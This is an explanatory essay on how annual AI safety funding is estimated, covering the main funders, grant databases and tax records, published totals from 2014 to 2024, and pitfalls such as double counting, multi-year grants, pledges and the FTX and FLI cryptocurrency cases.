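# How much money goes to AI safety each year: estimates, methods and projections

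## Who pays for AI safety work and where the payments are recorded

AI safety is a field of research and policy work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Its central technical problem, alignment, is how to design AI systems that follow their users' intentions and behave acceptably. AI safety funding pays for this research, policy work on the same risks, and field-building, which means recruiting and training people for both. Nobody publishes an audited total of annual worldwide spending. Analysts estimate it from lists of grants, tax returns, government budgets and guesses about what AI companies spend on their own staff. The records were created for other purposes, so two careful analysts can reach quite different totals for the same year.

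### What the money buys

Salaries are an obvious cost, but their share of the budget varies a good deal. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (McAleese, 2023) compares total expenses with wages in the tax returns of two American nonprofits. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organizations, and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, a technical lab. Wages therefore made up about five-eighths of MIRI's spending and less than a third of Redwood's. The rest of a typical budget goes on payroll taxes, health insurance, offices, travel, events and computing. Computing probably accounts for some of the difference between the two, because Redwood runs experiments on AI models while MIRI long did mostly mathematics.

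Computing and salaries are now pushing budgets up. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving, the field's largest grantmaker, describes encouraging its grantees to plan for more computing and higher salaries. Those grantees compete for staff with AI companies, and Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) mentions safety jobs at the big companies that could pay millions of dollars a year.

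Grants range from a few thousand dollars to sums that would have paid for the whole field a decade ago. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new alignment organization led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Fellowship programs can start with much less. The program that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which trains new researchers, began with a $250,000 grant in 2019 and had five fellows in its first cohort. It now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Policy grants pay for staff at places such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, who study how governments and companies should manage AI.

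### The payers

A primary donor is the person or institution whose own wealth or budget is the original source of the money. The largest known primary donors in AI safety are Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Forbes India's *Change agents* puts Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion and the assets of the couple's private foundation, Good Ventures, at about $10 billion. They hold more in donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity whose donors recommend where the money goes. The couple leave most grant decisions to Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), which also funds global health, farm animal welfare and other causes. Coefficient Giving has also been taking on other donors, who supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed across all its causes in 2025.

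Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, plays a similar role on a smaller scale and finances most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Some donors give directly rather than through grantmakers. McAleese lists Elon Musk's $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 and $15.6 million that an anonymous cryptocurrency holder gave to MIRI in 2021.

A regrantor is a fund that receives money from other funders and passes it on as its own grants. The standard example is the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). McAleese found that its median grant was about $23,000, compared with $265,000 for Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants. In 2022, about 40% of the LTFF's money came from Open Philanthropy, about half from direct donations, and the rest from other institutions. Its host organization, EA Funds, closed it in 2026 after more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, and replaced it with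 the Transformative AI Fund, which typically grants between $10,000 and $150,000. One reason for large funders to use regrantors is that they rarely have the staff to assess a $25,000 request and reply within weeks. A first grant of that size can decide whether a new project runs a pilot.

The difference between the two kinds of payer matters because money that goes from Moskovitz to Open Philanthropy, then to the LTFF, and then to a researcher can appear in two grant lists. To avoid counting it twice, McAleese removed Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF from his total. He kept the LTFF's own grants because about half of its income came directly from donors whose gifts appear in no other funder's list.

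Governments pay for AI safety work through research agencies and, more recently, through their own institutes. Government funding sometimes includes private donations. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), for example, announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy.

AI companies are the last large group of funders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind pay their own safety researchers from revenue or investors' money. This spending doesn't appear in grant records, so outsiders have to estimate it from the size of the teams.

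### The records

Estimates of philanthropic funding usually start with the funder's own grants database. EA Funds keeps a typical one, which lists the fund, grantee, amount and a project summary for each grant. EA Funds also used to publish its managers' reasons for each grant, but stopped because the reports took too much of their time. Coefficient Giving maintains a database for each of its funds, and until mid-2025 it also wrote a short page on most grants.

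Funders acknowledge that these lists are incomplete. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, its databases hold the "vast majority" of grants, typically added within a few months of the decision, though sometimes Coefficient Giving waits for the grantee to announce the grant first. Some entries combine several similar grants, and some are contracts. In rare cases Coefficient Giving withholds a grant because publicity could endanger the grantee or undermine the work, especially in sensitive political or legal settings. This suggests that policy work is more likely to be missing than laboratory research. The Transformative AI Fund plans to leave private grants out of its database but include them in its aggregate reports, so the sum of the individual entries will probably be lower than the fund's own total.

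Kavate (2024), in *Legacy Foundations Love Listing Out Their Grants. Billionaire Givers?*, found that nearly every major older foundation has a public grants database, but many of the biggest living donors do not. For example, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, do not have websites for their philanthropies. Totals built from these databases therefore overrepresent funders who choose to disclose their grants.

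Funding estimates can also be checked against recipients' tax returns. Most sizeable American nonprofits file a yearly return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and the public can read it. The form covers an organization's finances, executive pay, fundraising and grantmaking, and McAleese used it to compute his ratios for MIRI and Redwood. It records what an organization spent in a year, whereas a grants database records what a funder decided to give. Form 990 does not sort spending by cause, so it works best for organizations that work only on AI safety. Research groups inside universities do not file their own returns.

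Donors' names are mostly missing from public records. The IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications* explains that public charities generally need not reveal who gave to them, while private foundations, which file Form 990-PF, must disclose their contributors. An outsider can therefore learn who put money into a foundation like Good Ventures, but it is much harder to trace a donor-advised fund's gift to a public charity back to a person.

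Information on Form 990 also becomes public late. The IRS's *Annual exempt organization return* page sets the deadline at the 15th day of the fifth month after the accounting year ends, with an automatic six-month extension for any organization that asks. A nonprofit on the calendar year had to file its 2025 return by May 2026, or by November 2026 with the extension, so a salary payment from January 2025 may stay out of public view for 22 months. In Accounting Today's *Many nonprofits missed May 15 filing deadline*, a tax partner says that most nonprofits take the extension.

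The IRS then has to release the forms. In late 2022 ProPublica's *IRS Hasn’t Released Nearly Half Million Nonprofit Tax Records* described a backlog that had begun two years earlier. The agency cleared it in 2023, when Andrea Suozzo reported that ProPublica had added more than 900,000 newly released filings to its public database. Even without a backlog, tax returns are of little use for estimating what the field spent in the last twelve months.

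Government budget documents usually give a clear total but only a vague description of what the money is for. In 2022 UK Research and Innovation, the body that distributes much of Britain's public research money, announced £117 million for doctoral training centers in AI. The priorities included health, agriculture, defense, the creative industries and "responsible and trustworthy AI". An estimator would have to guess how much went to that last item, and then how much of it concerned severe risks. The NSF program was easier to estimate because its stated purpose was safety, but McAleese still had to read the synopsis and judge which lines of research it covered.

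Company filings are even less useful. Anthropic is now a listed company and must publish audited accounts, but accounting rules do not require it to report safety research separately from its other research. Without reported figures, McAleese multiplied a guessed team size by a guessed cost per employee. His range for Anthropic's safety staff in 2023 was 10 to 40, so team size alone made the estimate uncertain by a factor of four.

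Press statements and funders' own posts are the fastest source, and often the only one for the current year, but nobody audits them, and they tend to mix money already granted with money that someone hopes to grant. In March 2026 Coefficient Giving's chief executive warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. About six months later the organization reported that it was on course for nearly three times its 2025 figure. Plans changed, so neither statement was necessarily careless, but an analyst who relied on the first would have badly underestimated the total. Announcements by prospective donors are even weaker evidence. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the founders' promise to give away 80% of their equity at $112 billion, using the price at which the shares were first sold. No recipient has that money yet, and the promise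 does not specify a share for AI safety.

### Where the line falls

Even with perfect records, the total would depend on what the estimator counts as AI safety, so readers need the definition to interpret it. McAleese counts research on reducing risks from advanced AI, including existential risks (those that threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future), and leaves out work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and the labor market. He considers the risks from advanced AI more neglected and, in the long term, more important. His estimates of what universities contribute from their own funding ranged from $220,000 a year, for a small circle of academics close to the effective altruism movement, to $64 million, for a much wider group. He settled on about $1 million. Another estimate he discusses steeply discounts neighboring research on transparency and robustness, but still finds that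 academia contributes as much as all effective altruist funders combined. Coefficient Giving reports $46 million for technical AI safety in 2024, or $168 million including security and field-building. The growth rate also depends on the definition. From 2024 to 2025, the narrower figure more than tripled, to $157 million, while the broader one roughly doubled, to $351 million.

The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated worldwide spending on AI safety at about $9 million in 2017, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated effective altruist spending on it at about $40 million in 2019. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. These figures use different definitions, but the increase is so large that the differences explain at most a small part of it.

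## Published totals from 2014 to 2024

The $9 million figure for 2017 was a rough forecast from Sebastian Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, which the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) published on 1 February 2017 with estimates for 2014 to 2016. Later authors have published totals for 2019, 2020 and each year up to 2024. They mostly added up grants, whereas Farquhar added up spending, so the figures do not form a single series.

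### Spending from 2014 to 2017

Farquhar looked for organizations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than people. Some described themselves that way, and people in the field told him about others. If an organization also did unrelated work, he estimated the AI safety share from its mix of projects. He left out near-term AI policy, and computer scientists who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for other reasons. As far as possible he counted money in the year the work happened. The version of the post that CEA put on the Effective Altruism Forum has a breakdown by type of work, in millions of dollars:

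| Type of work | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, universities | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical, companies | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical, nonprofits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Outreach | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| Rationality training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | to be determined |
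| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research group focused on long-run strategy, did almost all AI safety work in 2014. Spending nearly doubled in 2015, mostly because MIRI grew and companies began to employ safety researchers. It doubled again in 2016, and by then more than 50 organizations had AI safety programs. MIRI's 2016 budget was $1.75 million, as much as the whole field spent in 2014.

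University researchers accounted for most of the 2016 increase, and most of their money came from grants by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Farquhar used the same spending schedule for all of these grants: nothing in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. He based it on aggregate data and acknowledged that it would be wrong for individual grants.

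The company figures are the weakest part of the table. Farquhar talked to researchers inside and outside the companies, estimated how much staff time went to safety, and multiplied by $300,000 per researcher, including overheads and computing. At that rate, $1.6 million pays for a little over five full-time people. One more researcher at Google DeepMind would have added nearly 5% to the total for the field. Farquhar also warned that company spending could exaggerate the field's growth, because several important researchers had moved from nonprofits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI, where they cost far more.

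The same post has two forecasts for 2017, $9.09 million in the table and $10.5 million in the text. Most of the gap is probably the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. Farquhar had no 2017 budget for CFAR, so he left that entry open in the table and assumed $1 million in his pie charts. Adding that million to the table's total leaves about $0.4 million unexplained. He revised the forum version after receiving comments, and may have corrected the table without changing the text. The text and table also differ on how much strategy budgets grew in 2016, with about 20% in the text and 61% in the table.

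McAleese's "about $9 million" therefore matches the table. Andrew Critch's *Time to spend more than 0.00001% of world GDP on human-level AI alignment*, a blog post from around the same time, gives the same total. Critch found about $5 million a year going to 24 technical projects and $4 million to 20 related ones, such as recruitment and qualitative studies. He used Farquhar's database, so his result is little more than a check on Farquhar's addition. Still, $9 million is the better number to quote because readers can see what went into it.

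Farquhar's 2017 figure is a weak estimate of what the field spent that year. He called his 2017 data "a very loose guess" and had not asked the research centers how quickly they expected to hire. He also left out FLI's next round of grants and a new center that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was planning.

### Estimates for 2019 and 2020

80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) reports that effective altruist donors gave $40 million to AI safety in 2019, about 10% of the $416 million they gave to all causes and slightly less than they gave to biosecurity.

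Most of the data came from Open Philanthropy's grants database. Open Philanthropy's grants often lasted three years or more and varied a lot in size, so 80,000 Hours averaged the grants from 2017 to 2019. It then guessed that other donors gave $30 million a year to causes concerned with the long-term future and to the effective altruism movement itself, and divided that sum among the causes based on its impressions. It left out donors who did not give as part of effective altruism. 80,000 Hours called its figures "extremely rough estimates" and had not checked them with the people involved.

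Averaging made a big difference. In the comments on McAleese's later post, a reader who was checking his arithmetic copied out a list of yearly amounts that appear to be Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants:

| Year | Grants ($ millions) |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.2 |
| 2016 | 6.6 |
| 2017 | 43.2 |
| 2018 | 4.3 |
| 2019 | 63.8 |
| 2020 | 19.6 |
| 2021 | 90.8 |
| 2022 | 118.7 |

Open Philanthropy gave the field very little in 2018 and fifteen times as much in 2019, so a single year's total can be misleading. Its average for 2017 to 2019 was $37 million a year, close to the 80,000 Hours figure for all donors. That leaves only about $3 million for everyone else, which seems low, so 80,000 Hours may have counted some of Open Philanthropy's grants under other causes.

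The list also shows that part of the apparent jump from $9 million in 2017 to $40 million in 2019 comes from money that donors had already committed in 2017. Open Philanthropy approved about $43 million of grants that year, nearly five times what Farquhar expected the whole field to spend, but recipients would have spent much of that money later. The 80,000 Hours average includes those grants.

The same 80,000 Hours post also gives a figure of $83 million for AI, which adds $43 million for the value of labor to the $40 million in spending. The labor figure values the work of about 430 highly engaged people at $100,000 each a year, a valuation that 80,000 Hours says could be wrong by a factor of ten.

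According to McAleese, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated in his book *The Precipice* that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. Open Philanthropy's grants alone exceeded the top of that range in both 2019 and 2021. The range is more plausible as an estimate of annual spending than of annual grants, since spending changes more slowly.

### McAleese's count of grants

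McAleese first published his count in 2023 and updated it in January 2025 with data for all of 2024. He selected the AI safety grants from the grants databases of Open Philanthropy and other large funders and added them up by year. His chart starts in 2014.

McAleese had to guess for some smaller sources. The members of Giving What We Can, who promise to give at least 10% of their income to charity, donated $22.7 million in 2021. He estimated that about a tenth of this went to charities focused on the long-term future, and that about $1 million a year went to AI safety. For the LTFF in 2023, he assumed about two-thirds of the grants were for AI safety.

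He mostly left small funds, university money and company budgets out of the chart, so he considers its totals conservative. He separately estimates company spending at $32 million a year. He included some large cryptocurrency gifts, among them about $25 million to FLI, but left out the $665 million in cryptocurrency that FLI received in 2021. That gift was about six times his total for all sources in 2024, and including it would have made the 2021 figure useless for showing a trend.

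McAleese used a moving average to smooth out the jumps in the grants. Each year's average is 0.4 times that year's amount plus 0.6 times the previous year's average. The weight of 0.4 comes from the standard formula 2/(*N* + 1), with *N* set to four years. For the Open Philanthropy amounts above, this turns a fall from $43 million in 2017 to $4 million in 2018 into a fall from about $19 million to $13 million. The smoothed line shows the trend better, but it lags behind real changes in giving.

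For 2024 he published this breakdown:

| Source | 2024 ($ millions) | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 63.6 | |
| SFF | 13.2 | Out of $19.86 million for all causes |
| NSF | 10.0 | US government research program |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | 9.9 | Research grants from OpenAI |
| FLI | 5.0 | Estimated from programs announced in 2024 |
| LTFF | 4.0 | Out of $5.4 million for all causes |
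| AI Safety Fund | 3.0 | Created by an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum |
| Manifund | 1.5 | Crowdfunding platform |
| Other | 1.0 | |
| Total | 111.2 | |

The $111 million includes $10 million that came through a government agency and $12.9 million that came through programs that AI companies set up, though people often describe the total as philanthropic funding. The other rows add up to $88.3 million.

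The main private funders gave about as much in 2024 as in 2023. By McAleese's figures, Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million in 2023, SFF $30 million and the LTFF $4.3 million, or roughly $80 million together. In 2024 the three gave roughly $81 million, with about $18 million more from Open Philanthropy and about $17 million less from SFF. Most of the additional money in 2024 came from OpenAI's grants and the AI Safety Fund, which companies had announced in late 2023.

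The Open Philanthropy row also depends the most on what counts as AI safety. McAleese's $63.6 million falls between Coefficient Giving's own narrow and broad figures for 2024 ($46 million and $168 million). Using $168 million instead would raise the 2024 total to about $216 million, before subtracting any grants that Coefficient Giving made to other funders in the table. The broad figure is arguably better for comparison with Farquhar's figures, because he counted strategy, outreach and even rationality training.

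McAleese puts the average increase at about $13 million a year, but growth from near zero in 2014 to $111 million in 2024 averages about $11 million a year. He may have fitted a trend line, or the figure may come from an earlier version of the chart.

The $111 million total has since reached a wider audience as an estimate of world spending. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times column, cites McAleese for the claim that global spending on existential risk from AI was "a little over $100 million" in 2024. It compares this with a paper by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk could be justified. The column gives 1% of GDP as about $300 billion and current spending as 0.03% of that amount. The comparison isn't quite fair, because McAleese left out companies' own safety teams and most government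 spending, and because $300 billion is about 1% of American GDP, not the world's. Adding his $32 million for companies would raise the share to about 0.05%. Even if McAleese's total were off by a factor of ten, anyone convinced by Jones's argument would still think the field drastically underfunded.

### The $189 million projection

A reader's projection of 2024 funding, posted in the comments on *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, is one of the more useful tests of these methods. The reader combined McAleese's figures with a few other sources and got $169 million, corrected to $189 million after someone else spotted an addition error. The table came with a warning that it did not account for uncertainty.

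The $189 million included $30 million for AI companies' own work and $20 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce, a UK government body. McAleese's 2024 table has no equivalent for either. Without them, the projection was $139 million, compared with a final count of $111.2 million:

| Source | Projected | Counted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 80 | 63.6 | −16.4 |
| FLI | 30 | 5.0 | −25.0 |
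| Jaan Tallinn / SFF | 20 | 13.2 | −6.8 |
| NSF | 5 | 10.0 | +5.0 |
| LTFF | 2 | 4.0 | +2.0 |
| Small donors and other | 2 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | 0 | 9.9 | +9.9 |
| AI Safety Fund | 0 | 3.0 | +3.0 |
| Manifund | 0 | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| Total ($ millions) | 139 | 111.2 | −27.8 |

The forecast for FLI was the furthest off. The reader assumed that FLI could turn roughly $600 million of donated cryptocurrency into $300 million and give it away evenly over ten years, or $30 million a year. Another reader replied that FLI did not seem to know how to spend its money and would give far less than that in 2024. The second prediction looks right, though McAleese's figure of $5 million is uncertain because FLI had not yet published a summary of its 2024 grants. More generally, the size of a fortune is a poor predictor of next year's grants unless the owner has a plan and staff for giving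 it away.

Without FLI, the projection was $109 million and the count was $106.2 million. The totals are close because the projection's errors happened to cancel. It was too high by $16.4 million for Open Philanthropy and $6.8 million for Tallinn, and it omitted the two company-backed programs, which supplied $12.9 million. A commenter had suggested adding OpenAI's $10 million. The remaining rows are not perfectly comparable. For example, the projection counted only the part of the LTFF's money that did not come from Open Philanthropy, while McAleese's $4 million is his estimate of the fund's AI safety grants.

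Funders' own plans were not much more reliable. The LTFF planned to spend $8.4 million across all causes in 2024, and McAleese predicted from this that more than $5 million would go to AI safety. He later found that the fund had made only $5.4 million in grants in total. The AI Safety Fund had $10 million when the companies announced it, and his 2024 count includes $3 million of that. OpenAI, by contrast, gave out nearly all of its $10 million.

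### How fast did funding grow?

Farquhar's total for 2014 was $1.75 million and McAleese's for 2024 was $111.2 million, which is 63.5 times as much. The implied annual growth rate is about 51% (the tenth root of 63.5, minus one).

The two ends of that calculation measure different things. For 2014, Farquhar estimated what two organizations spent. For 2024, McAleese added up grants from nine kinds of source, some payable over several years, and left out the company salaries that Farquhar would have included. Changing the 2024 total to allow for these differences gives a range of growth rates:

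| 2024 total used | $ millions | Annual growth since 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Without NSF and company-backed grants | 88 | 48% |
| McAleese's total | 111 | 51% |
| With his $32 million for company teams | 143 | 55% |
| With Coefficient Giving's broad figure | 216 | 62% |

The largest total is almost two and a half times the smallest, but the annual growth rates differ by only 14 percentage points because taking a tenth root shrinks the differences. It's fairly safe to say that funding grew by around half each year on average over the decade, but that average is misleading for shorter periods. Farquhar's table implies growth of 73% a year from 2014 to his forecast for 2017, while the rate from the 80,000 Hours figure for 2019 to McAleese's for 2024 is only 23%. Some of that slowdown is probably real, since rapid growth is easier from a base of two organizations, but the change from spending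 to grants inflates the 2019 figure, which exaggerates the slowdown.

Projections also depend on whether they assume a percentage increase or a dollar increase. Growth of 51% on the 2024 total would have added $57 million in 2025, while McAleese's average increase would have added $13 million. Both would have been much too low, since Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety alone rose by $111 million that year.

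## Pledges, grants, payments and spending

People use "funding" for at least five different sums. An asset is wealth that its owner could give away later. A pledge is a stated intention to give, usually not binding and often without dates. A commitment is a grant that a funder has approved, possibly payable over several years. A disbursement is money that reaches the recipient in a given year, and an expenditure is what the recipient then spends on salaries, computing and other costs. The same dollar can pass through all five stages over a decade, so a total that mixes them can count it several times or put it in the wrong year.

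### From asset to expenditure

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's stake in Anthropic is an asset. Moskovitz invested in the company's $124 million funding round in 2021, and Forbes India put the stake at an estimated $500 million in mid-November 2025. Earlier that year, the couple moved it into a nonprofit vehicle so that any large return would go to philanthropy. The move itself did not fund any research, and the stake could lose much of its value before it funds any. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked people who know the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose, say, 80% of their value within two years. One of them relayed a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude but would have guessed higher. A fall of that size would cut a $500 million stake to $100 million.

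The Anthropic founders' promise to give away 80% of their equity is a pledge. Other promises are harder to classify. The technology news site TNW writes that Anthropic has "committed" $200 million with the Gates Foundation and $150 million to place 1,000 fellows inside nonprofits. "Committed" could mean signed agreements or only a plan. Neither sum is specifically for AI safety.

The funding commitments to FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, are clearer. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that funders including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF committed over $30 million in 2025. The money is for expansion, so FAR.AI will presumably spend much of it in 2026 or later, and its 2025 budget was probably far smaller than $30 million.

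Governments also announce several years of money as one sum. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports C$300 million for LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio launched in 2025 to build safer AI systems. The money will pay for researchers, a Berlin office and computing, but the article gives no payment schedule. Spread evenly, it would add C$150 million a year to the field over two years, or C$50 million a year over six.

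Payments are harder to find. A commenter on a forum post by lukeprog pointed out that Open Philanthropy had recommended grants rather than giving away money directly. Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, paid many of those grants, so its tax return is better evidence of payments than Open Philanthropy's database. The return, Form 990-PF, lists grants paid during the year separately from grants approved for future payment, but it doesn't cover what the couple give through donor-advised funds.

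Recipients may spend a payment years after they receive it. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave MIRI $15.6 million, almost nine times its budget for 2016. MIRI had grown by 2021, but it could hardly have spent the gift in a year.

### One grant, dated three ways

McAleese explains the jumps in Open Philanthropy's yearly totals using the example of an $11 million grant in 2021 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* gives the amount as $11,955,246 over five years and the award date as January 2021. The grant renewed an earlier one of $5,555,550, also over five years. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* dates the earlier grant to August 2016 and says it supported the center's launch under the computer scientist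 Stuart Russell.

An analyst can enter each grant in the year of the award, divide it equally among five calendar years, or divide it among sixty months from the award date. In millions of dollars:

| Year | Year of award | Five equal years | Sixty equal months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5.56 | 1.11 | 0.46 |
| 2017 | 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 2018 | 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 2019 | 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 2020 | 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
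| 2021 | 11.96 | 2.39 | 3.04 |
| 2022 | 0 | 2.39 | 2.39 |
| 2023 | 0 | 2.39 | 2.39 |
| 2024 | 0 | 2.39 | 2.39 |
| 2025 | 0 | 2.39 | 2.39 |
| Total | 17.51 | 17.51 | 17.51 |

All three columns have the same total but different trends. By year of award, CHAI appears to receive nothing in eight of the ten years. When each grant is split equally across its years, CHAI's support is flat until it doubles in 2021, then flat again. When the grants are split by month, support peaks in 2021 and then falls 21%, because the last seven months of the old grant overlap with the new one. None of the columns shows what CHAI spent. A center that is still hiring will probably spend less than a fifth of its grant in the first year.

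The choice also affects the totals for the whole field, especially in the early years. The 2016 grant was about 85% of the $6.6 million that Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety that year, according to the list that a reader of McAleese's post copied out. On the same list, Open Philanthropy's grants grew by 31% from 2021 to 2022, from $90.8 million to $118.7 million. Spreading only the 2021 CHAI grant over five years changes those totals to about $81.2 million and $121.1 million, and the growth to 49%.

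Spreading one grant and leaving the others alone isn't a consistent method, of course. A rough alternative is to assume that every grant lasts three years, beginning in the year of the award, so that each year gets a third of its own awards and a third of the awards from each of the two years before. The table below applies this to Open Philanthropy's grants, using the reader's list up to 2022 and McAleese's own figures for 2023 and 2024:

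| Year | Awards ($ millions) | Change | Spread over three years ($ millions) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 19.6 | | 29.2 | |
| 2021 | 90.8 | +362% | 58.1 | +99% |
| 2022 | 118.7 | +31% | 76.4 | +32% |
| 2023 | 46.0 | −61% | 85.2 | +12% |
| 2024 | 63.6 | +38% | 76.1 | −11% |

In both 2023 and 2024, the two methods show funding moving in opposite directions. Awards fell sharply in 2023, but the spread total rose, as researchers were still spending the large grants of 2021 and 2022. In 2024 awards recovered, but the spread total fell because it no longer included the 2021 grants. The exact percentages are uncertain because the reader's list and McAleese's figures may define AI safety slightly differently. The direction of each change in the spread total is more certain, because with a three-year spread it depends only on whether awards that year exceeded those of three years earlier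 (2020 for 2023, and 2021 for 2024).

Award dates are better for studying donors, since they show when a funder decided to give more. For estimating how much work happens in a year, I would put more trust in the figures that spread each grant over three years, though three years is a guess and real grants vary in length. Farquhar attempted the same correction with a spending schedule for FLI's grants.

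### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund approved grants in 2022 that some recipients never received or could not keep. It opened in February with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, run by Sam Bankman-Fried, and closed in November when FTX went bankrupt. McAleese estimates from the fund's grants database that its AI safety grants between February and August totaled about $32 million. The largest grant he mentions was $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit, for its research assistant Elicit. Others were much smaller, such as $250,000 for a survey of when experts expect AI to outperform people.

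FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and many recipients had to return donations made after 11 August. McAleese therefore left out everything after 1 August. He warns that $32 million could still be too high, because the fund may not have paid all the grants it approved before then. He puts the total for February to June at about $20 million. If both figures are right, the fund approved more than a third of the money in the last weeks before his cutoff, and those grants are probably the most likely to have gone unpaid.

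The Future Fund's $32 million is a reasonable figure for commitments in 2022, but an upper limit for disbursements. The difference affects the trend because the fund gave nothing in 2023. Open Philanthropy's awards alone fell by 61% between the two years, and adding the Future Fund's $32 million to 2022 makes the fall 69%. If another funder later replaced a lost grant, counting both would also record two grants for one project. The best solution is to subtract unpaid and returned grants from the 2022 total, but this requires information from each recipient.

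### The $665 million gift to FLI

FLI received $665 million in cryptocurrency in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum. Most of it remained an asset after the transfer, so the gift paid for little work in the field that year.

The gift's effect on the 2024 total depends on how it is counted. Entering it all in 2021 adds nothing to 2024 and raises the 2021 total from Open Philanthropy's $90.8 million to about $756 million. Dividing it over ten years adds $66.5 million to 2024 and gives smoother totals, but FLI did not follow that schedule. Counting only the grants FLI made adds about $5 million to 2024, on McAleese's estimate.

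The third method is the best of these, but a full count would also include what FLI spends on its own staff and campaigns. The headline value of $665 million may be far more than the amount available for grants, because cryptocurrency prices move quickly and selling a very large holding can push the price down.

McAleese was right to leave the gift out of his chart, but he included a $25 million cryptocurrency gift to FLI that has the same problem on a smaller scale.

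### Investment in AI companies

Counting venture capital as AI safety spending can greatly overstate the total. Investors buy shares that they expect to be valuable, and the company can spend their money on anything from computing to marketing. A count of safety spending should include only what the company spends on safety work.

JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* describes a funding round of about $2 billion for Safe Superintelligence, the company founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The round valued the company at $30 billion. If all of it were counted as AI safety funding, it would be 18 times McAleese's total for 2024. At the time, the company had about 20 employees and planned to build superintelligence before releasing any product. Some of its research may well make AI safer, but nobody outside the company could say how much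 of the $2 billion would fund that research.

Even when a startup clearly works on safety, the money it has raised differs from its annual safety spending. Conjecture, a small alignment company, had raised $25 million when McAleese estimated that its safety team cost between $1.2 million and $5.5 million a year. He correctly used the annual cost, because the $25 million was to fund the company for several years. The gap was larger for Anthropic, which had raised over $7 billion and, by his estimate, spent $6 million to $32 million a year on safety.

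Market researchers often use "AI safety" for a much wider set of products. New Market Pitch's *AI Safety* covers the market for security, evaluation, monitoring and control of AI systems that businesses already use. Its examples range from Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, to LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes. Its totals may be useful to an investor but are little help in estimating funding for research on severe risks.

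Grants to AI companies are harder to classify. In 2017 Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit and received no shares. That was about 70% of Open Philanthropy's $43 million in AI safety grants that year, assuming the $43 million includes it. The grant belongs in a total of grants because it was philanthropy, but surely not all of it paid for safety research, since OpenAI was also building more capable models. Moskovitz's later investment in Anthropic does not belong in the total. If the nonprofit vehicle that holds the shares sells them and gives the proceeds to safety groups, those grants will count in the years it makes them.

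### Why the latest year looks low

Funders post grants after they approve them, so a count made soon after the end of a year misses some of that year's money. If a funder approves $100 million every year but posts a fifth of it after the following January, an analyst who counts every January will find $100 million for each earlier year and $80 million for the latest one. Funding will appear to have fallen 20% when it was flat. The next January's count will correct that year's figure but show the same false fall for the year after it.

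The reader's list of Open Philanthropy's grants has an entry of $30.9 million for 2023. McAleese's later figure for the same year is about $46 million, roughly 50% higher. Some of the difference may come from grants approved after the reader copied the list, so the delay may not explain all of it. Treating an early figure as final is still risky. McAleese published his 2024 total in January 2025, so it could also be too low.

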